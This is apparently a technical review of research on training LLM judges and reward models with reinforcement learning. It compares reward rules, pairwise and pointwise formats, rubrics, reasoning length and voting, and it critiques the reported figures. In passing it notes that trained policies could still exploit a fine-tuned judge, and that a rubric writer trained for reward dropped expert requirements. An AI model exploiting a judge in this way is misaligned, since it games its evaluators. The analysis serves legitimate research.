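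On PPE Correctness, the stricter reward made the judge with 8 billion parameters more consistent but no better at identifying the right answer. With the ordinary rule, the judge trained on both orders reversed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs. The stricter reward reduced this to 28.7% and raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%. But its accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58–59%, so the share it got wrong in both orders must also have risen, from about 24% to about 27%.

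#### Being close to the right score

JudgeLRM's rule adds up several rewards. Suppose the labels are 8 and 5 and the format is correct, which earns 1 point:

- Scores of 8 and 5 earn 2 for the order, 1 for the exact match and 0.2 for the margin, or 4.2 in total.
- Scores of 7 and 6 have the right order and are off by two points altogether, which earns 2 + 0.6. The margin is too small for the bonus, so the total is 3.6.
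- Scores of 10 and 2 have the right order and a wide margin, but are too far from the labels for the closeness reward. The total is 3.2.
- Scores of 5 and 8 have the wrong order, and the total is −0.5.

The reward depends most on whether the judge puts the two answers in the right order, and the other parts distinguish between judgments that already do. When Chen and colleagues removed the rewards for closeness and margin, the judge's agreement with human labels on PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 comparisons, fell from 78.3% to 75.8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens to the full reward lowered the F1 score to 71.3 and did not change agreement.

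Unlike RoboJudge, the Meta and Yale judges get partial credit for near misses. On the 0–9 scale, a prediction of 6 when the label is 8 gets a reward of (81 − 4) / 81, or about 0.95, whereas RoboJudge's exact-match rule would give it 0. This difference can change the best prediction when a judge is uncertain. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a label of 2 and a 40% probability to a label of 5. Under exact match, the best prediction is 2, the more likely label. Squared error makes 3 the best prediction, even though it is certainly wrong, because its expected squared error is 2.2, compared with 3.6 for a prediction of 2.

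RoboJudge's results show a slight trace of this. When it scored how well videos follow their instructions, reinforcement learning raised the share of exact matches with the human score from 47.1% to 51.2%, but the mean squared error also rose, from 0.671 to 0.688, because the misses were slightly larger. On physical plausibility, both measures improved.

The closeness rules need labels that include scores, which most preference data lacks. They also make the judge imitate the scoring habits behind the labels. For example, a judge can rank two answers correctly and still lose reward because GPT-4 would have scored both a point higher.

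#### More weight on the verdict

CompassJudger-2 also uses the match between verdict and label, but trains the judge differently. The judge learns from a larger model's filtered judgments, as in rejective fine-tuning, with an additional loss on the token that states the verdict. Zhang, Cao and colleagues derive this loss from the formula for reinforcement learning, arguing that the reward depends only on that token. But the judge's reasoning influences its verdict, so full reinforcement learning would adjust the reasoning too. The method is closer to supervised fine-tuning with extra weight on the verdict.

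The most successful version of the additional loss is

max(0, 10 − log p(correct verdict) + log p(wrong verdict))

Suppose the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The ordinary supervised loss on that token is 0.11, but this loss is 7.8. It reaches zero only when the correct letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. This loss therefore gives a wrong verdict more weight in training than it would have as one bad token among several hundred.

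The added loss raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1. About two-thirds of the gain came from one benchmark, RMB. Two other forms of the loss gave averages of 69.5 and 70.0, so extra weight on the verdict did not always help.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

The table compares judges before and after reinforcement learning. The tests differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

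| Judge and measure | Training before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (8 billion parameters), PPE Correctness | General instruction tuning | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| J1 (70 billion parameters), PPE Correctness | General instruction tuning | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| JudgeLRM (7 billion parameters), agreement with people on PandaLM | General instruction tuning | 64.0% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, average of four tests | General instruction data | 66.1% | 68.7% |
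| DeepSeek-GRM, average of four tests | General instruction data and sampled judgments | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| RoboJudge, exact agreement with people | Fine-tuning on judgments | 43.8% | 47.3% |

The two rows for DeepSeek-GRM are the most informative because they show the effects of both stages separately and together. Starting from 66.1%, fine-tuning on sampled judgments adds 2.7 points, reinforcement learning adds 2.6, and the two together add 3.8. If the judge learned entirely different things from each stage, we would expect a combined gain of about 5.3 points. So it seems to learn partly the same thing from both, and a judge with no example judgments can learn nearly as much from the rule alone. Liu and colleagues found this surprising.

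The gain of 1.1 points from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning also depends on how the judgments are generated. It was measured with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. When the researchers sampled a single judgment with some randomness, the results were 67.8% before reinforcement learning and 67.9% after it. When they added up the scores from eight samples, the results were 69.3% and 70.6%. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning made the errors less alike across samples, so that more of them cancel, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

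#### Cases that need reasoning

Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most where judging requires reasoning. They divided PandaLM into five domains, such as office productivity and entertainment, and estimated the share of questions in each that need reasoning to judge. Supervised fine-tuning improved the F1 score less in domains where this share was larger. On the fitted line, the gain shrank by about four points for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share. The advantage of reinforcement learning grew by about two points for the same increase.

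With only five domains, a straight line that fits as well as the one for supervised fine-tuning (R² = 0.53) would arise by chance about one time in six. The line for reinforcement learning fits much better (R² = 0.95), but the paper is inconsistent about the judge's baseline, which is the fine-tuned model in the figure's caption and the model before any training on judging in the text.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training the same Qwen2.5 models on the same data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. At 7 billion parameters, agreement with GPT-4's labels on the data's own test set was 82.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 83.7% with reinforcement learning. The difference was larger on PandaLM, which people labeled, at 73.6% and 78.3%. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.1 and 7.1 points. These judges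 seem to generalize better to new data when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained to copy judgments. But part of the benefit could come from the reinforcement learning prompt, which required the judges to write out their reasoning before the scores.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on stored pairs of good and bad outputs and doesn't sample new ones as the model changes. With 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 59.2% on PPE Correctness and EvalPlanner scored 52.8%. With 70 billion, J1 scored 72.9% and EvalPlanner 70.2%, but J1 was half a point behind on RewardBench. Sampling new outputs during training therefore helped the small judge more than the large one.

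J1's gains fit the argument about reasoning. The larger judge improved by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness, whose pairs come from tasks with checkable answers, but by only 0.4 points on PPE Preference, which consists of people's choices between chat answers. DeepSeek-GRM's gains don't fit it, because reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved its score on PPE Correctness by 0.2 points, less than on any of the other three tests, compared with 2.0 points on RMB. Liu and colleagues concede that generative judges need stronger reasoning to thoroughly examine answers to tasks with checkable answers.

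### When it mostly repairs the format

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale report that, after distillation, reinforcement learning helped mainly by improving the format of the judge's outputs. Malformed outputs fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

They also trained judges with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows each judge's agreement with the teacher (Krippendorff's alpha, times 100).

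| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | 85.99 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | 89.34 |

These figures measure what distillation adds to reinforcement learning. The judges without distillation were trained on only the teacher's scores, but the smaller one came within a point of the judge that learned from the teacher's reasoning. The larger judge benefited more from that reasoning. Agreement may understate the difference, since the gold judge gave much lower scores to policies trained against the judges without distillation.

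The squared-error rule helps explain why format came first. On valid outputs, an error of one point lowers the reward by 1/81, or about 0.012, while a malformed output gets a reward 2 lower than an exact score does. Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, the number used in this training, two scores are exact, three are off by one, two are off by two and one output is malformed. The malformed output gets an advantage of −2.47. The exact scores get 0.38 and those off by two get 0.31, so the update hardly distinguishes between them. If we replace the malformed output with another score that is off by two, the exact scores get 1.04 and those off by two get −1.18.

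If 5–10% of outputs are malformed and these failures are independent, 34–57% of groups of eight contain at least one malformed output. In those groups, the judge learns mostly to finish its answer properly. Once the rate falls below 1%, at most 8% of groups contain a malformed output, and the updates can depend mainly on accuracy. But the best versions of the judges came after only 100–200 training steps, which may have left little time for such updates.

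Format repair could also account for some of the gains elsewhere. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs when its output is readable, and the evaluation picks a winner at random when it isn't, then making another 5–10% of its outputs readable would raise its accuracy by one to two points. That is about as much as reinforcement learning added to the fine-tuned DeepSeek-GRM. Whether format repair contributed to that gain depends on how often the fine-tuned judge produced unreadable scores.

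### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each judge had learned before reinforcement learning. J1 and JudgeLRM started from general models with no training on judging, and they improved a lot. DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.6 points without sampled judgments and 1.1 points with them. Reinforcement learning added the least to the Meta and Yale judges, which had already learned from a strong teacher's reasoning, usually over two or three passes through the data. The finding about format repair applies to reinforcement learning after good distillation, so it doesn't contradict the large gains from a weaker start.

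*RM-R1* (2025) gives further evidence that the starting point matters. According to *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), this judge first derives a rubric for the case and then evaluates the answers by it. Whitehouse and colleagues list it among the judges trained by reinforcement learning. One set of RM-R1 models started from ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen models. Another started from Qwen models that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy on RM-Bench was:

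| Parameters | Start | Average | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 70.2% | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| 7 billion | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| 14 billion | Instruction-tuned | 76.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% |
| 14 billion | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 81.5% | 90.5% | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | Instruction-tuned | 79.1% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| 32 billion | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

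The distilled models are 12 to 17 points better at judging mathematics and one to four points worse at judging chat. Reinforcement learning evidently did not make up for the mathematical reasoning skill that the other models lacked, which is plausible because it can only reinforce what a judge already writes some of the time. The starting models may also differ in other ways, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

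The results also depend on the test set. Supervised fine-tuning does well on data that resembles its training examples, and the Meta and Yale researchers drew their test set from the same mixture as the training data. JudgeLRM's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was also small on familiar data and large only on PandaLM.

RoboJudge gives mixed evidence for this explanation. Ma and colleagues measured the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, where 1 would be perfect. On their own benchmark, supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement, raising the correlation from 0.401 to 0.700, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.719. On VideoPhy2, an outside test of general videos, the correlation for physical plausibility rose from 0.179 to 0.299 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.346 with reinforcement learning, which supplied more than a quarter of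 the total gain. Reinforcement learning also raised the correlation for following the prompt from 0.552 to 0.572. But on Physion-Eval, another outside test, the judge's score fell from 0.105 to 0.093 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where guessing scores 0.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, can also take more computing time than distillation. In the Meta and Yale experiments, one pass of supervised fine-tuning took about 10 hours on 8 graphics processors, and 100 steps of reinforcement learning took about 20 hours on 32. With two or three passes and 100–200 steps, reinforcement learning used roughly three to eight times as much computing time as distillation. A team with a strong teacher may gain more from better example judgments than from longer reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is easier to justify for a team that has only preference labels, because the method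 needs only those labels.

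## Should the judge score one answer or compare two?

J1's main version names the better of two answers, while the Meta and Yale judges mostly score one answer at a time. The format affects which mistakes a judge makes.

A judge can assess one answer (pointwise), compare two (pairwise), or read several together and rank or score them all (listwise). The table gives an invented example of each kind of judgment for the two replies to "Name two animal species that live in the ocean."

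| Format | What the judge reads | Possible judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | "Dolphin and shark." | Names two animals, as asked. Score: 8 |
| Pointwise | "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." | Accurate and in a full sentence. Score: 8 |
| Pairwise | Both answers | The first names two animals and the second names three. The first is better. |
| Listwise | Both answers and a third, "Dolphin." | Only the first names exactly two. Scores: 9, 6, 3 |

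In the second row, the judge misses the extra animal, which is easier to notice next to an answer that names two.

Papers use "pairwise" and "pointwise" loosely, because what a judge reads and what it writes are separate choices. A judge can read two answers and score each one, which J1 calls pairwise and DeepSeek calls pointwise. Most typical errors depend on what the judge reads.

### Order and cycles

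When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in PPE Correctness, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before any training on judging, changed its verdict on 44.1% of the pairs. Its accuracy barely changed, at 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, so accuracy in a single order is a poor measure of position bias.

On JudgeBench, the same model scored 67.4% in one order and 42.3% in the other, so the better answers there are probably spread unevenly over the two positions. Training with J1's reward for being right in both orders reduced the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed with the order from 37.4% to 26.0%. But the trained judge scored 52.3% in the first order and 64.6% in the second, so it seems to have switched to a milder preference for the other position. On PPE Correctness, a judge trained on both orders without that reward changed its verdict as often as one trained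 on a single random order.

Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random mistakes are enough to cause this. If the true order is A, B, C and each verdict is independently wrong 20% of the time, 16% of such triples produce a cycle. A judge can also produce cycles without making any mistakes. Suppose it prefers whichever answer wins on two of three criteria, and the answers rank as follows:

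- accuracy: A, B, C
- clarity: B, C, A
- depth: C, A, B

Answer A beats B on accuracy and depth, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and depth. Each answer wins once and loses once, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of them.

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, raise two further objections. A pairwise judge can't assess an answer on its own, and turning its comparisons into a reward for each answer introduces approximation errors.

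Pairwise judges can still be very accurate on familiar data. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested judges based on Qwen3-8B against verdicts from gpt-oss-120b:

| | Verdict without reasoning | Reasoning before the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0% | 94.8% |

The fine-tuned judge that reasons makes about half as many errors as the one that doesn't, but its training also included the teacher's written reasoning and reinforcement learning. These figures don't show whether comparing two answers works better than scoring one, because the researchers measured the pointwise judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which can't be compared with accuracy.

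### Ties and drifting scores

A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it. Its rankings can't form a cycle either, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But similar answers are hard to tell apart this way.

J1's pointwise judges can give 101 different scores, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, but the judges with 32 and 70 billion parameters still gave both answers the same score on 13–14% of the pairs in PPE Correctness. These ties happen because the scores cluster in a narrow range. Another J1 judge, which can either score one answer or compare two, gave scores between 8 and 10 most often in both formats. Two unrelated answers would tie one time in eleven if a judge used all the whole numbers from 0 to 10 equally often, and one time in three if it used only 8, 9 and 10 equally often.

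Whitehouse and colleagues found that this judge also scored the better and worse answers further apart when it read them together. They attribute the larger gap to training, where the pairwise format contrasts the two answers directly. Their pointwise instructions partly make up for the missing comparison by asking the judge to describe an ideal answer, write one if possible, and measure the real answer against it. But the judge may imagine a different ideal for each answer, in which case the two scores are based on different standards.

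The same score can also mean different things on different prompts. A judge might give an ordinary birthday message an 8 and a good but incomplete proof a 6, because gaps in a proof are easier to point out. This does little harm in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. It matters when a developer applies one threshold to all prompts, for instance by keeping every answer that scores at least 8.

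### J1's comparison of the formats

Whitehouse and colleagues trained pairwise and pointwise judges on the same pairs of answers, along with a multitask judge that learned both formats and can use either. The table shows their results on PPE Correctness. A pairwise judge is consistently right if it chooses the better answer in both orders, and a pointwise judge is consistently right if it gives the better answer the higher score.

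| Judge | Format | Accuracy in each order | Consistently right | Changed verdicts or ties | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Pairwise | 72.9%, 72.3% | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| 70 billion parameters | Pointwise | – | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | Pairwise | 74.6%, 74.2% | 65.2% | 14.5% | 74.4% |
| 32 billion parameters | Pointwise | – | 69.3% | 13.0% | 75.8% |
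| 32 billion, multitask | Pairwise | 76.8%, 76.2% | 67.0% | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| 32 billion, multitask | Pointwise | – | 70.6% | 10.5% | 75.9% |

(The last column follows from the others. It averages the two orders for pairwise judges and counts half of the ties as correct for pointwise judges.)

According to Whitehouse and colleagues, pairwise judges do better when each pair appears in one random order, and pointwise judges do better when the verdict has to be consistent across both orders. But with one random order, a pairwise judge whose verdict depends on the order still gets half of those pairs right by luck, while a pointwise judge gets no credit for a tie. If ties get half credit, the pointwise judge is less than a point behind in two of the three comparisons and 1.4 points ahead in the other. On this evidence, the two formats are about equally good at identifying the better answer.

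The share of changed verdicts is slightly uncertain. The accuracies imply that the ordinary pairwise judge with 32 billion parameters was right in only one of the two answer orders on 18.4% of pairs, but the paper reports changed verdicts on only 14.5%. The difference may arise because some outputs had no readable verdict.

Training a judge both to score single answers and to compare pairs improved it at both tasks. Its pairwise accuracy rose from 74.6% to 76.8%, and the share of pairs that it scored in the right order rose from 69.3% to 70.6%. However, it changed its pairwise verdicts more often than the judge trained only on comparisons.

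Averaging several scores is a better way to break ties than tossing a coin. When the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge scored every answer 32 times and Whitehouse and colleagues compared the averages, its accuracy rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. The pairwise judge reached 73.7% with a majority vote of 32 verdicts. A coin toss on the ties would have supplied about seven of the pointwise judge's ten points, so the improvement in judgment itself is about three. (The five subset scores printed for the averaged judge have a mean of 77.8%, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

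### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

A pointwise judge seems to need scores as labels, which Jian and colleagues describe as expensive and noisy. J1 uses ranked pairs instead. The judge scores each answer without seeing the other, and earns the reward if the two scores rank the pair correctly.

This makes the reward for one judgment depend on another. Suppose the judge scores the better answer 8, 7, 7 and 6 in four attempts, and the worse answer 8, 5, 6 and 5. If the rule pairs these scores in order, the first pair is a tie, so the better answer's 8 gets no reward even though it is the highest score that answer received. This is because the judge happened to score the worse answer too high in the matching attempt. The 6 gets the full reward because it is paired with a 5.

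PaTaRM reduces this element of luck by comparing each score with the other answer's average:

reward for scoring the better answer s = f(s − average score of the worse answer) if s is above that average, otherwise 0

reward for scoring the worse answer s = f(average score of the better answer − s) if s is below that average, otherwise 0

The function f can give a fixed reward for any margin or one that depends on the margin's size. In the example, the averages are 7 and 6. With a fixed reward of 1, the 8 and both 7s for the better answer now earn 1, and the 6 earns 0 because it isn't above the worse answer's average. Of the scores for the worse answer, only the 8 earns 0, because it isn't below the better answer's average. The update therefore discourages those two judgments. A separate penalty subtracts 0.5 for incorrect tags and 1 for an invalid score.

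Jian and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on pointwise examples built from pairs, then applied this rule with GRPO. They also trained Bradley–Terry models on the same data.

| | RewardBench, 8 billion | RM-Bench, 8 billion | RewardBench, 14 billion | RM-Bench, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3 | 78.1% | 71.0% | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Bradley–Terry model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 89.9% | 70.9% |
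| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% |

The scalar models are two to three points better on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, however, they do slightly worse than models with no training on judging, while PaTaRM improves by seven to eight points. The 8-billion-parameter models also chose among eight answers to each request in AlpacaEval, where another model compares the chosen answers with those of a fixed opponent. With answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 20.0% for PaTaRM's choices, 14.7% for the scalar model's and 14.2% for random ones. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, PaTaRM and the scalar model both reached 59.9%, two points above random choice.

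These results show that preference pairs can be enough to train a useful pointwise judge. They are not evidence that scoring is better than comparing, because the Bradley–Terry models also score one answer at a time.

PaTaRM judges by a rubric that combines general criteria with criteria for the particular case. The rubric can depend on the answer as well as the prompt, so PaTaRM might score one answer for depth and another answer to the same prompt for brevity. The pointwise judge in *CE-RM* (2026) avoids this by first writing one set of criteria for the request, then using it to assess each answer separately. Reinforcement learning trains the judge in both steps, again without score labels.

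The paper reports that this judge, CE-RM-4B, outperforms much larger pairwise judges on common benchmarks and in Best-of-N selection, and that policies trained on its scores improve more. If these results hold up, a judge can compare two answers well by scoring each separately, as long as it applies the same standard to both. But the judges also differ in their training, so the scoring format may not explain the results.

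None of these methods ties a score to a set level of quality. If the reward depends only on ranking the better answer higher, a judge that correctly ranks two answers with scores of 9 and 8 earns full reward whether both are excellent or both are poor. *CE-RM* suggests that future work add a small number of reliable score labels as anchors.

### Scoring several answers in one text

DeepSeek-GRM combines features of single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison. It reads any number of answers to a prompt together and writes a single text that ends with a score for each. The criteria come before the scores in that text, so the judge applies the same criteria to every answer. The scores give a ranking without cycles, and unlike a pairwise judge, DeepSeek-GRM can also score a single answer.

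Scoring several answers in one text doesn't avoid the other problems. The order of the answers can still influence the scores. Ties remain possible, as in the programming task where DeepSeek-GRM gave both programs an 8. An answer's score can also depend on the other answers in the text. It might get an 8 next to a weak answer and a 6 next to an excellent one, so scores from different texts are hard to compare even when the prompt is the same.

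Scoring two answers instead of naming the better one doesn't seem to make a pairwise judge less accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues trained three versions of their pairwise judge with 8 billion parameters. Across both parts of PPE, the version that wrote the letter of the better answer was 59.8% accurate, the version that wrote two scores was 60.2% accurate, and the version that wrote both was 59.5% accurate. Developers can also use the scores to rank more than two answers.

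### When each format fits

A pairwise judge suits decisions between two answers, especially if the developer can run it in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair is doubtful. Excluding every such pair for J1's multitask judge would keep 83% of PPE Correctness, and the judge would be right on about 81% of the remaining pairs. This is useful for building preference data, where a developer can discard doubtful pairs.

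Comparing pairs is slow in reinforcement learning, because the judge has to grade every answer in a group, and eight answers form 28 pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training a policy with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one. They used pointwise judges for most of their experiments. To get finer distinctions than whole numbers allow, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to an 8, the score is 7.4, so two answers that would both have received a 7 can get different rewards.

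Scoring several answers together makes most sense for small groups of fairly short answers, when only their ranking within the group matters. A pointwise judge is the obvious choice for applying a fixed quality threshold across many prompts, but J1, PaTaRM and CE-RM are all trained without labels that tie a score such as 7 to a particular level of quality. The Meta and Yale judges do have such labels, but the labels include any drift in the teacher's own scores.

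## Do written criteria, longer reasoning and repeated sampling improve the verdict?

In any of these formats, developers can use more computation for a single verdict by having the judge write out its criteria first, reason for longer, judge the same case several times, or run a program to check a claim.

### Written criteria

Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether criteria, which they call principles, help a prompted judge. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each case and scored the answers by them, repeating this four times. They kept only the criteria that led to scores matching the label, and gave these to GPT-4o and a weaker judge, Gemma-2-27B. They tested both judges on Chat Hard, a set of difficult chat pairs from RewardBench, and on the IFEval part of PPE Correctness, where the instructions contain requirements that a program can check.

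| Criteria | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma, Chat Hard | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| The judge's own | 75.9% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o's, filtered by the label | 77.8% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

Writing its own criteria did not help GPT-4o. Gemma's Chat Hard score rose by almost five points with its own criteria and almost nine with filtered criteria, but its IFEval score changed little with either.

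A judge in practice could not get the filtered criteria, because the filter used the labels of the test cases. For example, if a short answer is labeled as better and one of GPT-4o's four lists of criteria includes brevity, the filter will probably keep that list, which then hints at the right verdict. GPT-4o's gains of 1.7 and 1.5 points are small given this help.

DeepSeek-GRM's criteria are a fairer test because the trained judge wrote them without seeing the labels. They helped GPT-4o slightly more than the filtered criteria did. Giving DeepSeek-GRM the filtered criteria instead of its own lowered its score by 1.3 points on both tests. Training may therefore have taught DeepSeek-GRM to choose criteria better than GPT-4o does, although differences this small could be chance.

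Removing the criteria from DeepSeek-GRM lowered its average over four tests from 69.9% to 67.5%. It lost 4.0 points on RewardBench and just under two on each of the others. The average loss of 2.4 points is nearly as much as reinforcement learning added to a judge trained without sampled judgments. But a judge that skips the criteria also writes less before its verdict, so some of the loss may come from the shorter text.

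Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge and also had it write a rubric for each instruction. They gave the rubrics to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that scores answers without reasoning. Before this judge was fine-tuned, the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 87.8 to 89.7, and policies could still exploit the judge. The rubrics presumably helped less because the fine-tuned judge had already learned most of the gold judge's standards from the gold judge's scores.

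Training a model to write more useful criteria can also make the criteria describe the task less well. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built a system called ReVeR, in which one model writes a rubric from the instruction alone and another uses it to score each answer separately. They first trained the rubric writer on a teacher's rubrics, then used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever the judge, following its rubric, scored the preferred answer higher.

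The second stage raised average accuracy on eleven tests from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on instruction-following prompts for which experts had written rubrics, the share of ReVeR's criteria that matched an expert's fell from 48.3% to 39.0%. Yes-or-no requirements often leave two answers tied, and a tie earned no reward. The rubric writer therefore dropped requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish and added general qualities such as accuracy, which the judge scores on a scale.

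### Longer reasoning

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from the three Meta and Yale judges with 8 billion parameters, which learned from short, medium and long versions of the teacher's reasoning. Increasing the reasoning from about 43 to 200 tokens raised agreement with the gold judge by 6.1 points, to 86.0, while increasing it from 200 to 982 tokens added only 3.4 points.

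However, judges that reason do not always score higher than judges that don't. The fine-tuned judge with 14 billion parameters and no reasoning reached 87.82, above both smaller judges with shorter reasoning, though its size probably helped. The differences between reasoning and non-reasoning judges are much larger when a policy is trained against them, which a later section covers.

DeepSeek's results suggest that longer reasoning may not improve the verdict. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, as a judge on 300 cases from RewardBench. It scored slightly below the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM, though DeepSeek-GRM was tested on the full benchmark.

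| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM (27 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 78.3% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that long reasoning does not significantly improve a general judge. But with 300 cases the standard error is about two points, so the gap of 1.1 points in the averages means little. The scores for separate categories differ much more. R1 was 12 points better on the reasoning pairs and 15 points worse on the safety pairs. A plausible explanation is that R1 can check a solution very well but had no training on how the labels treat risky requests, which more reasoning can't make up for.

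The two experiments also compare different things. The Meta and Yale judges share a base model and a training method, and differ mainly in how much reasoning they write. The gold judge in that experiment also reasons at length, so a student that reproduces more of its reasoning should come closer to its scores. R1 and DeepSeek-GRM differ in size, training and reasoning length. Long reasoning therefore seems to help a trained judge, but it is a poor substitute for the training.

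During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM learned to write longer judgments where there was more to check, although length was not part of the reward rule. Its judgments grew most on the reasoning pairs, hardly grew on chat, and became slightly shorter on safety. Its accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose from 79.2% to 83.8%.

### More criteria or a worked solution

Two judgments of the same length can differ greatly in content. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges with 8 billion parameters on judgments in several styles. For the "breadth" style, a model merged several sampled assessments into one that covers more criteria. A "depth" judgment starts with a solution to the task, which is then used to assess the answers on about three criteria. A mixed judge was trained on breadth examples for matters of preference and depth examples for tasks with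 a correct answer. The table shows accuracy on these two kinds of task.

| Style | Preference, after SFT | Correctness, after SFT | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assessments | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Breadth | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Depth | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

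The breadth judge produced the longest judgments, averaging 824 tokens compared with 702 for depth and 731 for the mixture, but it was the worst at correctness in both stages. One of the paper's examples, a chemistry question about which of several reactions is most likely, suggests why. One answer is right, and the other discusses more of the options but reverses the reactivity of potassium and magnesium. The breadth judge chose the longer answer, citing its comprehensive analysis and detail, while the depth judge worked out the reaction first and chose the right answer.

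After supervised fine-tuning, the breadth judge was better on preference and the depth judge was better on correctness, as Zhang and colleagues argue. After reinforcement learning, the depth judge was as good as the breadth judge on preference, so a developer who had to use one style for everything would do better with depth, which means solving the task first. The mixed judge was better than both. After reinforcement learning, its style matched the kind of task 95% of the time, up from 73%, although the reward depended only on the verdict.

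There is also a limit to how much adding criteria helps. Merging up to four assessments improved the breadth judge, but keeping only the ten most frequent criteria worked better than keeping them all. A criterion that appears in only one of four assessments apparently misleads the judge more often than it helps.

### Voting

A judge that samples its text with some randomness can assess the same case several times. DeepSeek-GRM adds up each answer's scores across these judgments. For example, if two answers score (7, 6), (5, 6) and (8, 6) in three judgments, the totals are 20 and 18, so the first answer wins.

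A majority vote gives the same result here, but the two methods can differ. With scores of (6, 7), (6, 7) and (9, 5), the second answer wins two of the three judgments, but the first has the higher total, 21 to 19. Adding scores gives more weight to judgments with a large margin. It also makes ties rarer, because the total of three scores from 1 to 10 can take 28 values instead of 10. DeepSeek's researchers shuffle the answers before each judgment so that a preference for one position partly cancels out.

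The table shows the results for the judge with 27 billion parameters. The last two rows use a filter that the next subsection explains.

| Judgments per case | Average | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy decoding | 69.9% | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% |
| 1, sampled | 67.9% | 85.2% | 62.4% | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 70.6% | 87.7% | 64.9% | 60.3% | 69.5% |
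| 32 | 71.0% | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.7% |
| 8, filtered | 72.0% | 89.8% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| 32, filtered | 72.8% | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% |

Liu and colleagues measure the gain from voting against a single sampled judgment, which scores 67.9%. On that basis, voting over 8 judgments adds 2.7 points and voting over 32 adds 3.1. But a developer who runs only one judgment would use greedy decoding, which scores 69.9% with the same compute. Compared with that, 8 judgments add 0.7 points and 32 add 1.1, so most of the measured gain only recovers the accuracy lost to random sampling, which voting requires.

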